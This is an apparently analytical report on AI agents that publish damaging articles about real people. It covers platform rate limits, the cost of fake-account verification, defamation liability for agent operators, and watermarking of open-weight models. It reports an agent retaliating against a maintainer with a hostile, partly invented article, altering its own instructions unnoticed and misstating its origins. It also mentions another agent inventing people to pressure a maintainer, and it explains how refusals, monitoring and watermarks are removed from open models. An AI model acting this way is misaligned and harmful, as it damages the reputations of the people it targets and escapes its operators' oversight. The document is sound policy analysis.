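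Labelling honest agents could also mislead readers about dishonest ones. Once people expect AI text to carry a label, they may assume that a human witness wrote any page without one. A malicious operator who strips the label would then seem more credible because everyone else complies. Neither experiment tested this directly, because neither mixed labelled and unlabelled messages. A platform can reduce the risk by explaining that a missing label means only that nobody has declared or detected AI.

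## Rate limits and the cost of posting

A rate limit caps how often an account, a network address or a credential can do something, such as publish a post or open a pull request. Unlike a label, it works even when nobody knows an agent is behind the account, because the platform only has to count actions. It also gives people time to notice an attack. But a platform can limit an account to two posts a day for years without learning who runs it.

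### The limits platforms use

The simplest rate limit is a posting cap. In May 2026, X cut the daily limit for free accounts from 2,400 posts to 50 posts and 200 replies, according to Engadget's *X accounts are limited to 50 posts and 200 replies a day*. Myle reports in *X Limits Free Users To 50 Daily Posts, 200 Replies Per Day* that a $3 monthly subscription removes the cap.

A waiting period stops a new account from posting, or gives it fewer rights, until the account reaches a certain age. Users of Hacker News, a forum for programmers, asked for restrictions on new accounts in early 2026. In response, the forum's moderator discussed slowing down the section where people present their own projects, according to Key Discussions' *Hacker News moves toward restricting Show HN posts* (2026).

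GitHub, which hosted MJ Rathbun's article, added several ways to limit posts to a project in 2026. In February, GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026) announced that projects could turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, the people allowed to change the code directly. GitHub's *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026) describes a cap, added in June, on how many pull requests an outsider can have open in a project at once, though maintainers can exempt people they trust. Later that month, GitHub's *Restrict issue creation to collaborators only* (2026) extended the collaborators-only setting to issues, the posts in which users report bugs and request features.

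The June cap counts open pull requests, excluding drafts, so the number an account can submit in a day depends on how fast maintainers close them. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, collected 1,786 pull requests that maintainers of 76 popular projects had marked as "slop", meaning low-value AI output. Of those closed without being accepted, maintainers closed half within about six hours. At that pace, an account with a limit of one could submit about four a day.

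Most of the accounts in that study would never have reached a cap. The 1,786 pull requests came from 1,074 authors; the median author had opened one, and one account had opened 52. Raskin and colleagues could count only the pull requests that maintainers marked, so some authors probably opened more than the study shows. An agent can also move between projects, as MJ Rathbun did. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* acknowledges that a cap within one project does not stop someone from opening pull requests in hundreds of them, and says that GitHub is exploring controls that work across projects.

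Projects seldom write caps on pull requests into their rules. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli read 281 AI policies for *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) and found 188 countermeasures against slop. Only three capped the number of pull requests and nine restricted new or outside contributors, while 91 threatened to close bad pull requests with little or no review. Some projects may use GitHub's settings without mentioning them in a policy.

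Willison (2026) describes Vouch, a system by the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto that lets people contribute to a project only after an existing contributor vouches for them. Contributors can also "denounce" users to block them. Hora and colleagues report that Ghostty, one project that works this way, states in its policy that its list of denounced users is public and invites other projects to consult it. A mistaken entry on such a list could damage someone's reputation.

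A deposit is money that a user puts down before posting and loses by breaking the rules. X's subscription also puts a price on posting, but subscribers who follow the rules don't get their money back.

### The price of attacking a thousand people

Suppose an operator wants to publish one article about each of 1,000 people on a platform that allows two posts a day per account. A single account would need 500 days. Fifty accounts would need ten days, and 500 accounts could finish in one. In general, the number of days is

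$$d = \frac{N}{a r}$$

where *N* is the number of targets, *a* the number of accounts and *r* the number of posts each account may publish in a day. An operator can get around any cap by opening more accounts or by waiting.

Many platforms try to make extra accounts costly by requiring a code sent to a phone number. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards defeat this check by receiving the code and passing it on for a fee. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average fees over the year to July 2025, from an index that covers more than 500 platforms. The table applies these fees to the 1,000 articles.

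| Country of the phone number | Average fee | 50 accounts, ten days | 500 accounts, one day | 500 accounts if 21% of attempts work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $5 | $50 | $240 |
| United States | $0.26 | $13 | $130 | $620 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $162 | $1,620 | $7,700 |
| Japan | $4.93 | $247 | $2,465 | $11,700 |

The last column shows a pessimistic case for the operator, in which 21% of attempts to verify an account succeed and the vendor charges for failures too. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they had that success rate with one large vendor and a rate of over 90% with another.

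At the American fee, the one-day campaign costs 13 cents per target. The Jerusalem Post quotes Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the research, calling the costs "absolutely trivial". The operator would also need to disguise where the accounts connect from, which these fees don't cover. Few operators would have to pay the Japanese fee, because most social networks don't show readers where an account was registered. WhatsApp and Telegram do show the phone number, and verifications there cost about a dollar on average, compared with ten cents on X.

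Prices rise steeply when an account has to look trustworthy. *SecuritySnack*, a report on account sellers by the security company DomainTools, found a site asking between £5 and €300 for a Google advertising account. At €300 each, 50 accounts would cost €15,000 and 500 would cost €150,000. People buy advertising accounts for purposes other than posting, so these prices are only a rough guide to how much a platform could raise an attacker's costs by giving full posting rights only to established accounts.

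The ten-day plan also works only if the accounts survive for ten days. If the platform closes each one after its first attack, the operator needs 1,000 accounts, even if they spread the attacks over more days. Those accounts would cost only $260 at the American fee, so removing accounts works best where replacing them is expensive. A $20 deposit that the platform keeps when it closes an account would raise the total to more than $20,000, while an honest user would eventually get the $20 back. Platforms do remove accounts on a large scale. MediaPost reports that Reddit takes down about 100,000 bot accounts a day.

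A posting limit achieves little when accounts are cheap, as X's new cap shows. Under the old allowance, one free account could have posted about all 1,000 people in a day. Doing so now takes 20 accounts, which cost about $2 in total to verify. One account with a $3 subscription would also be enough, but paying for it usually leaves a payment record, which would help tracing more than the cap does.

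### One article is enough

A spammer earns little from each message and must send many, so a cap that raises the cost per message can make spamming unprofitable. Someone attacking a reputation, however, may have only one target. MJ Rathbun needed one article and one comment linking to it, and a cap low enough to prevent that would make a platform useless to everyone else. In the formula, a single target takes one account and one post, and even a €300 account might not deter someone with a serious grudge.

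The operator can also publish all 1,000 articles in an afternoon on a website they control, where there is no posting cap. Rate limits on other sites then affect only how the operator spreads links to the articles, and a page that people find by searching, like the one about Ines, doesn't need those links.

### Where limits help

Rate limits are more useful against pile-ons, in which many accounts repeat an accusation until it looks like common opinion. The cost of phone verification alone would have done little to protect the commenter who reported harassment by 300 bots, since verifying 300 accounts costs $78 at the American fee.

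Restricting who can reply works better. Since 2017, GitHub (2017) has let maintainers temporarily limit comments, issues and pull requests to existing users, past contributors or collaborators. If only past contributors can comment, 300 newly bought accounts cannot comment there, whatever they cost. Under that limit, the AISI agent that invented people to put pressure on a maintainer would first have had to get a contribution accepted under each name.

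One person can register many accounts on Moltbook, the site for agents. Fortune (2026) reports that the site claimed more than 1.6 million registered agents in February, but that researchers at the security company Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners in its database. One of the researchers, Nagli, said he had told his own agent to register a million accounts.

Making new accounts wait before they can post helps if someone uses that time to act. AISI took three days to notice what its agents were doing, so a one-week wait would have prevented any accounts they had just opened from posting before staff stopped the runs. It would do less against a malicious operator, who can open accounts in advance or buy old ones. It also does nothing for Ines if no one is watching the agent and she doesn't know it exists.

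A cap is most likely to stop careless operators. Someone who starts an agent and leaves it alone for a week is unlikely to buy it extra accounts, so the cap limits how much harm it can do before they check on it. On GitHub, pull requests that an agent opens count towards its user's own limit, so an operator who contributes code under the same account may notice when the agent has used up that limit. The cap is less effective if the agent can open accounts by itself.

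Restricting contributions can also prevent the quarrel that leads to an attack. Among the slop pull requests for which Raskin and colleagues could identify who closed them, maintainers personally closed 90% and bots closed 6%. If matplotlib had accepted pull requests only from collaborators, or had banned unregistered agents, MJ Rathbun could not have submitted the one Shambaugh rejected. But the agent might still have found someone to blame, and a collaborators-only setting would have shut out the newcomers for whom Shambaugh had set the task aside.

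### Limits per person and the cost to contributors

If a rate limit applies to each operator rather than each account, an operator can't post more by buying accounts. At two posts a day, an operator with 1,000 targets would need 500 days to post once about each, however many accounts they had. On Moltbook, a limit of two posts a day would have allowed 3.2 million posts a day if applied to each agent, but 34,000 if applied to each owner.

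Such a limit depends on credentials that tie accounts to one person, and these can be borrowed or bought. DomainTools lists a seller of TikTok accounts advertised as having already passed China's real-name check. Checking only that a user is human is easier. Since March 2026, Reddit has asked accounts that behave like bots to prove that a person is present, for example with a face scan on the user's own phone, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) adds that users need not reveal their identity. That protects anonymous users, but one person could presumably pass the check for several accounts.

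Limits also burden people who have done nothing wrong, including targets. Someone who tried to answer 300 hostile accounts individually on X would reach the limit after 200 replies, while each hostile account would have its own limit. On GitHub, switching off pull requests hides the existing ones from everyone. In Shambaugh's case, this would have hidden the closed request that connected the article to the agent's account.

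Ordinary contributors lose most when a project admits only people it already trusts. Robles and German (2026), in *Open Source Stewardship Communities*, found projects that still welcome bug reports and discussion but restrict who may write code. OpenAI's Codex accepts code by invitation only, Ladybird takes no public pull requests, and Ghostty requires a maintainer to vouch for first-time contributors. These projects restrict code mainly because their maintainers can now have an agent write a change faster than they can review a stranger's. None of them did so to prevent personal attacks.

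Robles and German argue that outsiders lose a way to influence the software. They can still ask for a feature that the maintainers don't care about, but they can't improve its chances by building it. Vouching may also favour people who resemble the existing members, because people tend to form relationships with others like themselves. Open-source projects have traditionally found new maintainers among strangers who started by contributing a small fix. If that route closes, a project may have nobody to take over when its maintainers leave, and the problem could take years to show.

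Hora and colleagues point out that there is no good measurement yet of how many legitimate contributors these restrictions discourage. In the survey behind *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), when a newcomer's pull request looked AI-assisted, reviewers preferred to ask for evidence that the change worked and that someone would take responsibility for it, rather than close the request automatically. In thirty responses, reviewers asked for limits on volume, such as a cap on how many AI-written pull requests one person can have open. Such a cap is much easier on newcomers than vouching, because someone with a single fix never reaches it. For the same reason, it would not have blocked MJ Rathbun's single pull request to matplotlib.

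## When the operator is liable for what the agent published

If Shambaugh had learned the real name of MJ Rathbun's operator, he would most likely have had to sue for defamation to get damages or a court order to remove the article. Defamation is the civil wrong of publishing a false statement that damages someone's reputation. He would have struggled to win, because much of the article was opinion and the operator claims not to have ordered it or read it before it went online.

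### The elements of defamation

American defamation law varies by state, within limits the Supreme Court has drawn from the First Amendment. England and Wales share one body of defamation law, partly set out in the Defamation Act 2013.

| Element | United States | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Reference to the target | Readers must be able to tell whom the statement is about | The same |
| Publication | At least one other person must receive the statement | The same |
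| Falsity | The claimant usually has to prove that the statement is false | The defendant has to prove that it is substantially true |
| Opinion | Protected unless it states or implies a fact that can be proved false | A defence of honest opinion |
| Fault | Negligence if the claimant is a private person, "actual malice" if they are a public figure | No fault needed, but the defendant must have taken part in publishing the statement |
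| Harm | Actual harm, which courts presume in some cases | Serious harm to reputation, either caused or likely |

Negligence here means failing to take reasonable care over whether the statement was true. Actual malice means that the defendant knew the statement was false or published it despite serious doubts about its truth. The term has little to do with spite.

Shambaugh could easily prove the first two elements. The article named him in its title, and the agent put it on a public website. The agent then linked to it in a comment on the closed pull request. Willison (2026) quotes the comment: "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." According to Rathbun, the agent posted this comment twice because the first link had the wrong address.

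### How much of the article was opinion

The agent's follow-up post lists the article's main arguments, so we can test them one at a time. The last row of the table comes from the comment.

| Passage | Could Shambaugh prove it false? |
|---|---|
| "his 25% speedup merged, my 36% speedup closed" | Probably not, because both halves appear to be true |
| "No technical review. Purely based on contributor identity" | Only in part. He did close the request because an agent had sent it, but he had also set the task aside for newcomers |
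| "This is ego and insecurity, not project protection" | Probably not, because it is a guess about his motives |
| "Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib" | No, because "prejudice" and "hurting" are too vague to test |

An American court would ask whether a reasonable reader would take each passage as a statement of fact. Calling something an opinion does not protect it if it implies false facts that it does not disclose. But the agent gave its reasons for calling Shambaugh a hypocrite, and anyone could read the closed request and judge them. The passage about ego is more likely to be taken as fact because it attributes a state of mind to a real person, though a reader would probably still see that the writer could not know what Shambaugh felt.

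Shambaugh would have a stronger claim over what the article left out or made up. Many American courts accept that true facts can be defamatory if the writer arranges them to give a false impression. The article ignored the project's reasons for wanting a person involved, and he says it also presented invented details as fact. Those details would help his case only if they made people think less of him, but many programmers think well of a maintainer who rejects code from bots.

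His claim therefore looks weak, although he and HIIG both call the article defamatory. But a claim over the page about Ines would probably survive any objection that the page is only opinion, because it accuses her of a crime, taking bribes, and whether she took them is a question of fact.

In England, the operator's denial would undermine the obvious defence, honest opinion. That defence protects a defendant who gives the basis for an opinion that an honest person could hold on the facts, but it fails if the claimant shows that the defendant did not hold the opinion. An operator who never read the article can hardly have held the opinions in it. The Defamation Act 2013 has a separate rule for statements that another person made, but an agent is not a person. The public interest defence has a similar problem, because the defendant must have believed that publishing the statement was in the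 public interest. It is unclear how an English judge would treat opinions that nobody held.

Shambaugh might also fail to prove enough harm. He spent hours on the day of the attack writing his own account, and later wrote that this had "thankfully worked, for now". That success would weaken a claim for damages. HIIG argues that the harm from such an article builds up as search engines index it, journalists repeat it and other AI systems absorb it, but in this case most of the repetition included Shambaugh's side of the story. Ines would have no such coverage. Her page might have only forty readers, but the harm could be serious if they include the archive's trustees.

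### An operator who gave the order

If the operator told the agent to attack Shambaugh, fault is fairly easy to establish. The operator used the agent as a tool for writing and publishing, and is in the same position as someone who dictates an article to a secretary. Shambaugh put the chance of this or similar involvement at 20%.

A lawsuit could also settle who was right. In both countries, a claimant can ask the court to order the defendant to hand over relevant documents, which here would include the prompts, the session history and older versions of the personality file. The court can penalise a party who destroys them.

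### An operator who did not read the article

The operator's statement describes an agent with a lot of freedom. The operator had told it to build a website, blog frequently about its work, and set itself reminders to check for mentions and respond to issues. The operator could then read the blog instead of getting messages from the agent.

#### The agent as an employee

One argument for holding the operator liable is that the agent was doing its job. Under the rule of respondeat superior, an employer is normally liable for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. The operator had assigned the agent to answer maintainers and write blog posts, so an angry blog post about a maintainer arguably falls within its duties.

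Agency law was made for people, and courts could extend it to software only by analogy. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) cites the standard American definition of agency, which requires the agent to consent to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and software cannot consent. Kolt still finds agency law useful for describing the problem, because the operator of an AI agent, like an employer, has less information about the work than the agent doing it and has to leave some decisions to the agent.

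A comment from MJ Rathbun's account disputed the analogy, arguing that a boss can retrain, warn or dismiss a subordinate, while an operator can do little more than add a line to the agent's instructions. But MJ Rathbun's operator could rewrite the personality file, revoke the agent's access to GitHub or switch it off at any moment, which is more control than an employer has over an employee. The comment also excused the operator on the ground that the operator's advice came only after the attack. The timing would make no difference under the employment rule, and in a negligence claim it would count against the operator, who gave no such advice when it could have prevented the attack.

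#### Negligent set-up and supervision

Shambaugh would probably count as a private person and need to prove only negligence. He had not sought a public role in debates about AI-written code before the attack, and a defendant cannot make someone a public figure by attacking them. The operator might still argue that maintaining a popular library made Shambaugh a public figure in those debates.

The personality file can be used both for and against the operator. It contained instructions to "call things out" and to treat almost everything as "fair game". It also required the agent to tell the user about any change to the file, yet the operator could not say when two of its most combative lines appeared. Either the agent ignored that instruction or the operator paid no attention. In the operator's defence, Shambaugh found the file strikingly ordinary and knew of no earlier attack of this kind,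 so a reasonable person in early February might not have expected one.

That defence is weaker for anyone who sets up a similar agent now, because the case has been reported around the world. It also seems to address the wrong risk, since fault in defamation concerns falsehood, and it was already common knowledge in February that language models make things up. An operator who lets one publish articles about named people without anyone checking the facts takes an obvious risk of spreading falsehoods, even if they never consider that it might retaliate.

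American judges sometimes express reasonable care as a comparison of costs. A person is negligent if they skip a precaution and

$$B < P L$$

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it and *L* is the size of the harm. Reading an article of 1,100 words takes about five minutes. If one unread article in a hundred about a named person did $20,000 of damage, the expected harm would be $200 per article, far more than most people would charge for five minutes of reading. These figures are invented, but the result would survive large changes to them. The operator would not even have to read every post. The software could hold back only those that name a private individual, and a reader of Shambaugh's blog who was building such a tool pointed out that it would have left the article waiting as a draft.

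Actual malice is much harder to prove. An operator who has not read an article cannot know that it is false or have doubts about it, and failing to check is usually not enough. An American politician libelled by an agent might therefore lose because the operator never read the article, while an operator who read the draft and had doubts could be liable. The rule was meant for journalists, who normally read what they publish, but it gives operators an incentive not to read what their agents write.

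#### Leaving the article up

The operator's conduct after the attack is easier to criticise. Courts in both countries have held property owners and occupiers responsible for defamatory notices that someone else put up on their property, if the owner or occupier learned of the notice and unreasonably left it there. The operator was able to post a statement on the agent's blog, so they could presumably have deleted the article too.

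The operator says they told the agent to act more professionally after it reported negative feedback on GitHub, but the article stayed online. Since the operator knew enough to correct the agent's tone, they probably also knew enough to read the article. They eventually apologized, according to The Decoder: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

This argument avoids the question of who decided on the attack. But courts developed the rule for statements posted on walls and noticeboards, and how it applies to websites is less settled in the United States than in England. It also covers only the harm done after the operator found out, when Shambaugh's own version of events was already spreading. And since Shambaugh asked GitHub to preserve the GitHub account as a public record, the operator could argue that Shambaugh wanted the article to remain visible from then on.

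#### Liability without fault

In principle, an English claimant needs none of these arguments, because a publisher's care and intentions are no defence to most claims. The dispute would be over whether the operator published the article. In cases about internet companies that merely carried posts, English judges have required knowing involvement in publishing the words in question. An operator could argue that they knew the agent published things but did not know about these words. But this operator, unlike a company that carries strangers' posts, built the blog's only author and told it to write. Inforrm, a media law blog, describes the identity of the publisher as one of the hardest questions that AI-generated statements raise in England.

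If a US state adopted the stricter rule, making operators liable for every false statement by their agents, the law would face a constitutional objection. The Supreme Court has held that states may not impose liability for defamation without fault, at least where the subject is of public concern.

### California's AB 316

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

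Hardly anyone had tried to avoid liability in court by blaming the AI system itself. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) reports no known case in which a defendant succeeded with this argument, and cites Air Canada as one that failed. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02, ruling that a company is responsible for everything on its website, including what a chatbot produces.

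Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, initially opposed the bill. They feared it would bar defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system had behaved, even evidence that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly to blame. The final text expressly allows such evidence. The Children's Advocacy Institute, one of the bill's sponsors, says in its letter *Request for Signature* (2025) that these changes ended the opposition and that the bill passed unanimously.

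Under the compromise, MJ Rathbun's operator could not argue that they aren't liable because the agent acted by itself. They could still use the same facts to make a stronger argument, that they weren't careless because nobody could have expected the agent to do this. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

The law may change even less in a defamation case. An American claimant has to prove fault, so an operator can win without raising any defence if the claimant has no evidence of negligence. According to the Senate committee's analysis, claimants must still establish every element of their case. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, acknowledged that the bill does not make cases easier to prove. Ines would still have to show that the page about her was false, that the operator was careless and that she suffered harm.

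AB 316 is still useful because it states who has to answer for the harm. The Children's Advocacy Institute compares the operator to the negligent owner of a dangerous dog, who cannot blame the dog. It adds that AI has no insurance or bank account, so an injured person who could only blame the AI would get nothing. The comparison suits AB 316 because the dog's owner is negligent. Many American states, including California, make owners pay for a bite even if they were careful, but AB 316 does not impose the same liability on careful operators.

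### What the courts have decided

The leading American decision on AI and defamation is about a chatbot's answer to one user. Inforrm describes how Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving a gun rights group. After several failed attempts, it produced a false story that Mark Walters, a radio host, was involved in embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025 without a trial. The court gave three reasons, each sufficient on its own:

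- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, because he knew ChatGPT's limits and had seen repeated warnings.
- Walters had not shown negligence, or the actual malice that he needed to prove as a public figure.
- He had no damages to recover, since Riehl had concluded that the story was false.

An article that an agent publishes differs from the chatbot answer in the OpenAI case on almost every point. Its readers, who can number in the thousands, did not ask a chatbot a question, may see no warning, and have no earlier failed answers to make them suspicious. The finding on fault is the most likely to apply to an agent's operator, but it depended on what OpenAI had done, and OpenAI had not let an agent publish a blog unsupervised.

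An operator might still use the first reason, arguing that no reasonable reader would believe a page that openly says an AI agent wrote it. A label meant to protect the target would then help the operator avoid liability. This would be a poor rule, because the experiment on political messages found that people who knew an AI had written a message were persuaded just as much. Inforrm notes that the reasoning in Walters may become harder to sustain as more people trust AI and stop checking its answers.

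Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025 over answers its AI gave about him, and later sued Google over statements by its AI tools. In *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, Calvert (2026) calls Starbuck's theory of actual malice in the Google case "sensational". The article's subtitle refers to a chatbot that "allegedly rats out its maker", which suggests that Starbuck is using the chatbot's own statements as evidence against Google.

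If a court accepts that kind of evidence, claimants will look for more in agents' blogs. They would find plenty to quote in MJ Rathbun's, where the agent called its article a "counterattack" and a "takedown", and listed "Research is weaponizable" among the lessons it had learned. These phrases show hostility, but actual malice requires knowing that a statement is false or seriously doubting its truth. They also aren't evidence of what the operator knew, unless the operator was reading the blog. And the agent once claimed to have deployed itself, so its accounts of its own history are not very reliable.

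A third case may come closer to the operator's position. *When AI defames, is a human to blame?* (Satterfield, 2026) reported in November 2026 on a University of Tennessee coach's defamation case that tests the law on AI-generated content. If the human in such a case read the text and chose to post it, they are an ordinary publisher, and a ruling against them would have little bearing on agents that post by themselves. The two Starbuck lawsuits and Walters all concern what a chatbot told the people who used it. The Air Canada case is closer in one respect, because the company put the chatbot on its own website and left it to talk to the public, but it was about a discount, not anyone's reputation.

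### When the vendor or the software maker shares the liability

Suing MJ Rathbun's operator would recover little money if they turned out to be a student with no savings. A target might prefer to sue the company whose model wrote the article or the people who made the agent software. HIIG lists the model's developers, the designers of the agent's environment, and whoever deployed the agent among those who might be responsible.

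The model vendor is only distantly involved in the publication. It sends text to the operator's program before anyone else has read it, and the program decides what to do with it. The vendor normally doesn't know that the text will become a public article or that the person in it is real. A claim against the vendor would be stronger if it ran the agent itself and posted from its own account, or if it learned that a particular customer's agent was attacking someone and continued to serve it. The second possibility may discourage vendors from helping targets, because a vendor that searches its logs and finds the session can no longer say it didn't know.

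The maker of the agent software could face a claim that its design was unsafe. OpenClaw's default personality file tells the agent to modify the file, according to Shambaugh, and nothing required MJ Rathbun to ask before publishing an article about a real person. But MJ Rathbun's personality had been heavily altered, and the software's maker could blame that instead. American courts have also been reluctant to apply product liability to software. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, explains that they usually treat standalone code as a service, not a product, although this may be starting to change. Even where product liability applies, it mostly covers bodily injury and property damage. AB 316 prevents both the vendor and the software maker from blaming the AI's autonomy, but it does not create a new claim against them.

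HIIG suggests that the EU's AI Act could be another source of responsibility, counting OpenClaw agents among the general-purpose AI models whose providers must assess and reduce risks to fundamental rights. This seems mistaken, because OpenClaw is a program that calls models, and the Act reserves that duty for providers of the most capable models. Even if the duty applied, regulators would be the first to deal with a breach, and the target would not receive any fine.

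#### Several agents working together

Suppose a coordinating agent receives a request for an article about the archive. It asks a second company's agent to research Ines and a third company's agent to write the text. The research agent confuses her with another woman of the same name who was convicted of taking bribes. The writing agent repeats the error, and the coordinator publishes the article. The false accusation, the damaging text and the decision to publish came from three different agents.

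Srinivasan argues in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal that existing rules do not handle harm well when a coordinator chose the agents involved while it was running. Product liability has a doctrine for makers of components, but it assumes that somebody chose the parts in advance. Respondeat superior requires a principal who authorised the act, and no person authorised this combination of agents. Courts can divide responsibility among several wrongdoers only if they know what each one contributed, and agents rarely keep a full record of what they pass to each other. AB 316 does not specify which of the companies involved loses the right to blame the AI.

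She proposes that regulators require a log of every handoff between agents, and a verifiable identity that ties each agent to its developer. Legislators would then set a rule for sharing liability. They could make each developer liable for the whole amount, divide it according to fault, or presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless that developer proves otherwise.

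The logs would help Ines, but she could use the identities to trace only the developers, not the person who asked for the article. That person is still the natural first defendant because they started the process and controlled the article's publication, even if they never heard of the research agent. The difficulty that Srinivasan describes is greatest when the companies argue over who should reimburse whom. If the law makes each company liable for the whole amount, Ines can collect from one and leave the companies to settle reimbursement among themselves.

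### The case against strict liability

Shambaugh has called for rules on operator liability without specifying how strict they should be. Under strict liability, an operator would have to pay for a defamatory article even if they had supervised the agent carefully. This would spare the target from having to prove anything about prompts, personality files or supervision, all of which the operator controls.

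The main objection to strict liability is that careful operators would pay for harm they could not have prevented. Haykel points out that agents can cause harm even without gross negligence in their design, and gives the example of Operator, an early OpenAI agent. It spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, although OpenAI had added safeguards against exactly that. Supporters of strict liability can reply that the loss should fall on the operator, who chose to run the agent, rather than on the target, who had no say. An operator can also keep the risk close to zero by not letting the agent publish anything about real people. This reply works well for a hobby project like MJ Rathbun, but less well for an agent whose purpose is to publish about people, such as one that summarises court cases for a local newspaper.

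The newspaper example shows why free speech is a more serious concern. If a reporter and an agent both took care but made the same mistake about the same trial, American law would protect the reporter, while strict liability would make the agent's operator pay. Operators would respond by avoiding true stories that they could not prove beyond doubt. Having an editor review the agent's draft is a usual way for a newspaper to exercise care, but it would be no defence under strict liability. If the aim is to make newspapers review drafts, negligence law can already require that.

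Strict liability could also make the wrong people pay. A hobbyist who installs free software and changes a few lines would bear the full cost of a failure the model might have caused, despite having less money and expertise than the vendor. The operator could sue the vendor for a contribution, but would need the kind of technical evidence that the rule was supposed to spare Ines from providing. The vendor's terms of service may also limit what its customers can claim from it.

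Haykel discusses two alternatives. The first would give companies immunity from lawsuits if they accept outside audits and disclose how their systems work. That might prevent some attacks, but anyone harmed by a compliant company's agent would get no compensation from that company. The second is a no-fault fund that pays victims without deciding who was to blame. A fund would be quicker than a lawsuit, but Ines wants people to stop believing that she takes bribes, and a payment without a finding of fault would not clear her name the way a court judgment would.

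A better way to solve the evidence problem would be to keep the fault requirement but make the operator prove that they took care. Ines would show that the page came from the operator's agent and falsely accused her. The operator would then have to produce the instructions, the logs and any pre-publication checks. Operators would win if they had kept records and reviewed posts about real people, but not if their only defence was that they had not been watching. American courts might object to this rule too, since they normally require the claimant to prove fault, but it conflicts less with their decisions than strict liability does. Neither rule helps a target who has nobody to sue, and either might fail to make operators more careful.

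## Agents that run on open weights

An operator who downloads a model and runs it at home is harder to sue than a vendor's customer, because the record most likely to identify them is only on their own computer. Other records exist, but how much they reveal depends on where the model runs and how careful the operator is.

### What goes missing without a vendor

If an agent's model runs on the operator's machine, nobody else receives the prompts, and the operator can delete them. The biggest loss is the account-linked log, because a canary search is impossible without it. The protocol by Chocron and colleagues does not cover these agents.

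A developer that has published a model's weights also cannot disable the copies that others have downloaded. By contrast, a vendor that hosts a model can stop an agent by closing the account it runs on, even without knowing who runs it. A platform can still block an open-weight agent from posting, but the agent can keep writing and open an account elsewhere.

A vendor usually trains its model to decline some requests and also runs separate software that scans for misuse. When someone downloads the weights and runs an agent on them, that software stays with the vendor, so the vendor can't monitor the agent at all. The training is in the weights, so the downloaded model still refuses some requests until somebody trains it not to. People share versions of popular models that no longer refuse.

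A hosted model may well have written MJ Rathbun's article about Shambaugh, since the agent's operator said they used models from several providers. Shambaugh argues that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such an article if someone asked through their websites, and that may be true of a blunt request. But if a hosted model did write it, the vendor's refusals and monitoring didn't stop the attack, so losing them with open weights would matter less than losing the vendor's logs.

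An operator who runs the model can also leave out the usual kind of watermark, because the operator chooses the software that picks each word, and that software applies the watermark.

### Marks built into the weights

A developer can instead build the watermark into the weights, so that the model favours certain words whatever software runs it. But people constantly modify open models. They store the weights less precisely to save memory (quantization), delete some of them (pruning), combine two models (merging), or train a model further on their own examples (fine-tuning). *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) tested the existing methods against these ordinary changes. No method survived all of them, though most survived some. One method, Unremovable, puts its watermark in an extra layer that standard models don't have, so a user can remove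 it by switching that layer off.

A watermark built into a model's weights is a small shift in how likely the model is to choose certain words. Further training weakens the watermark because it adjusts those probabilities to fit new text, and nothing in that text reinforces the shift. Merging the model with an unwatermarked one also dilutes it.

Newer marks last longer. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, alter the last layer of the model, which scores every token in the vocabulary before the software picks one. The change raises the scores of a secret group of tokens. Passages with similar meanings tend to get the same group, which helps the mark survive paraphrasing. To test a text, the developer compares how likely it is under the marked model and under the unmarked original:

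$$\text{LLR}(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{p_{\text{marked}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{p_{\text{original}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens, and each term compares the probabilities that the two models assign to the next token, given the tokens before it. Text from the marked model tends to score higher because it contains more of the favoured tokens.

With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, the detector recognised 91% of paraphrased passages from one model and 79% from another. These passages came from texts of only 200 tokens, so a full-length article might be easier to recognise. When Bakshi and colleagues trained a marked model to follow instructions, the detector still recognised all of its news-style text but only 70% of its answers to instructions. This result is less encouraging for tracing agents, which do most of their writing in response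 to instructions. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) reports a mark that survives merging better than an earlier one did, but it may not survive other kinds of change.

OpenStamp also works only if the developer keeps the original weights private, so it can't be applied to models that are already public, and an operator who wants unmarked text can keep using those. Even a mark that survives every modification identifies only the model, which thousands of people may have downloaded.

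### Three places to run the same model

The records that an open-weight model leaves depend on whose computer runs it.

| Where the model runs | Who else holds records | What they contain | Who can cut off the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An inference company, which runs models and sells access to them | The company | Account, payment, timing, perhaps prompts and replies | The company, but a competitor may offer the same model |
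| A rented computer | The computing provider | Account, payment, network address, running times | The provider, by shutting down the machine |
| The operator's own hardware | Only the internet provider | The subscriber's name and address | Nobody outside |

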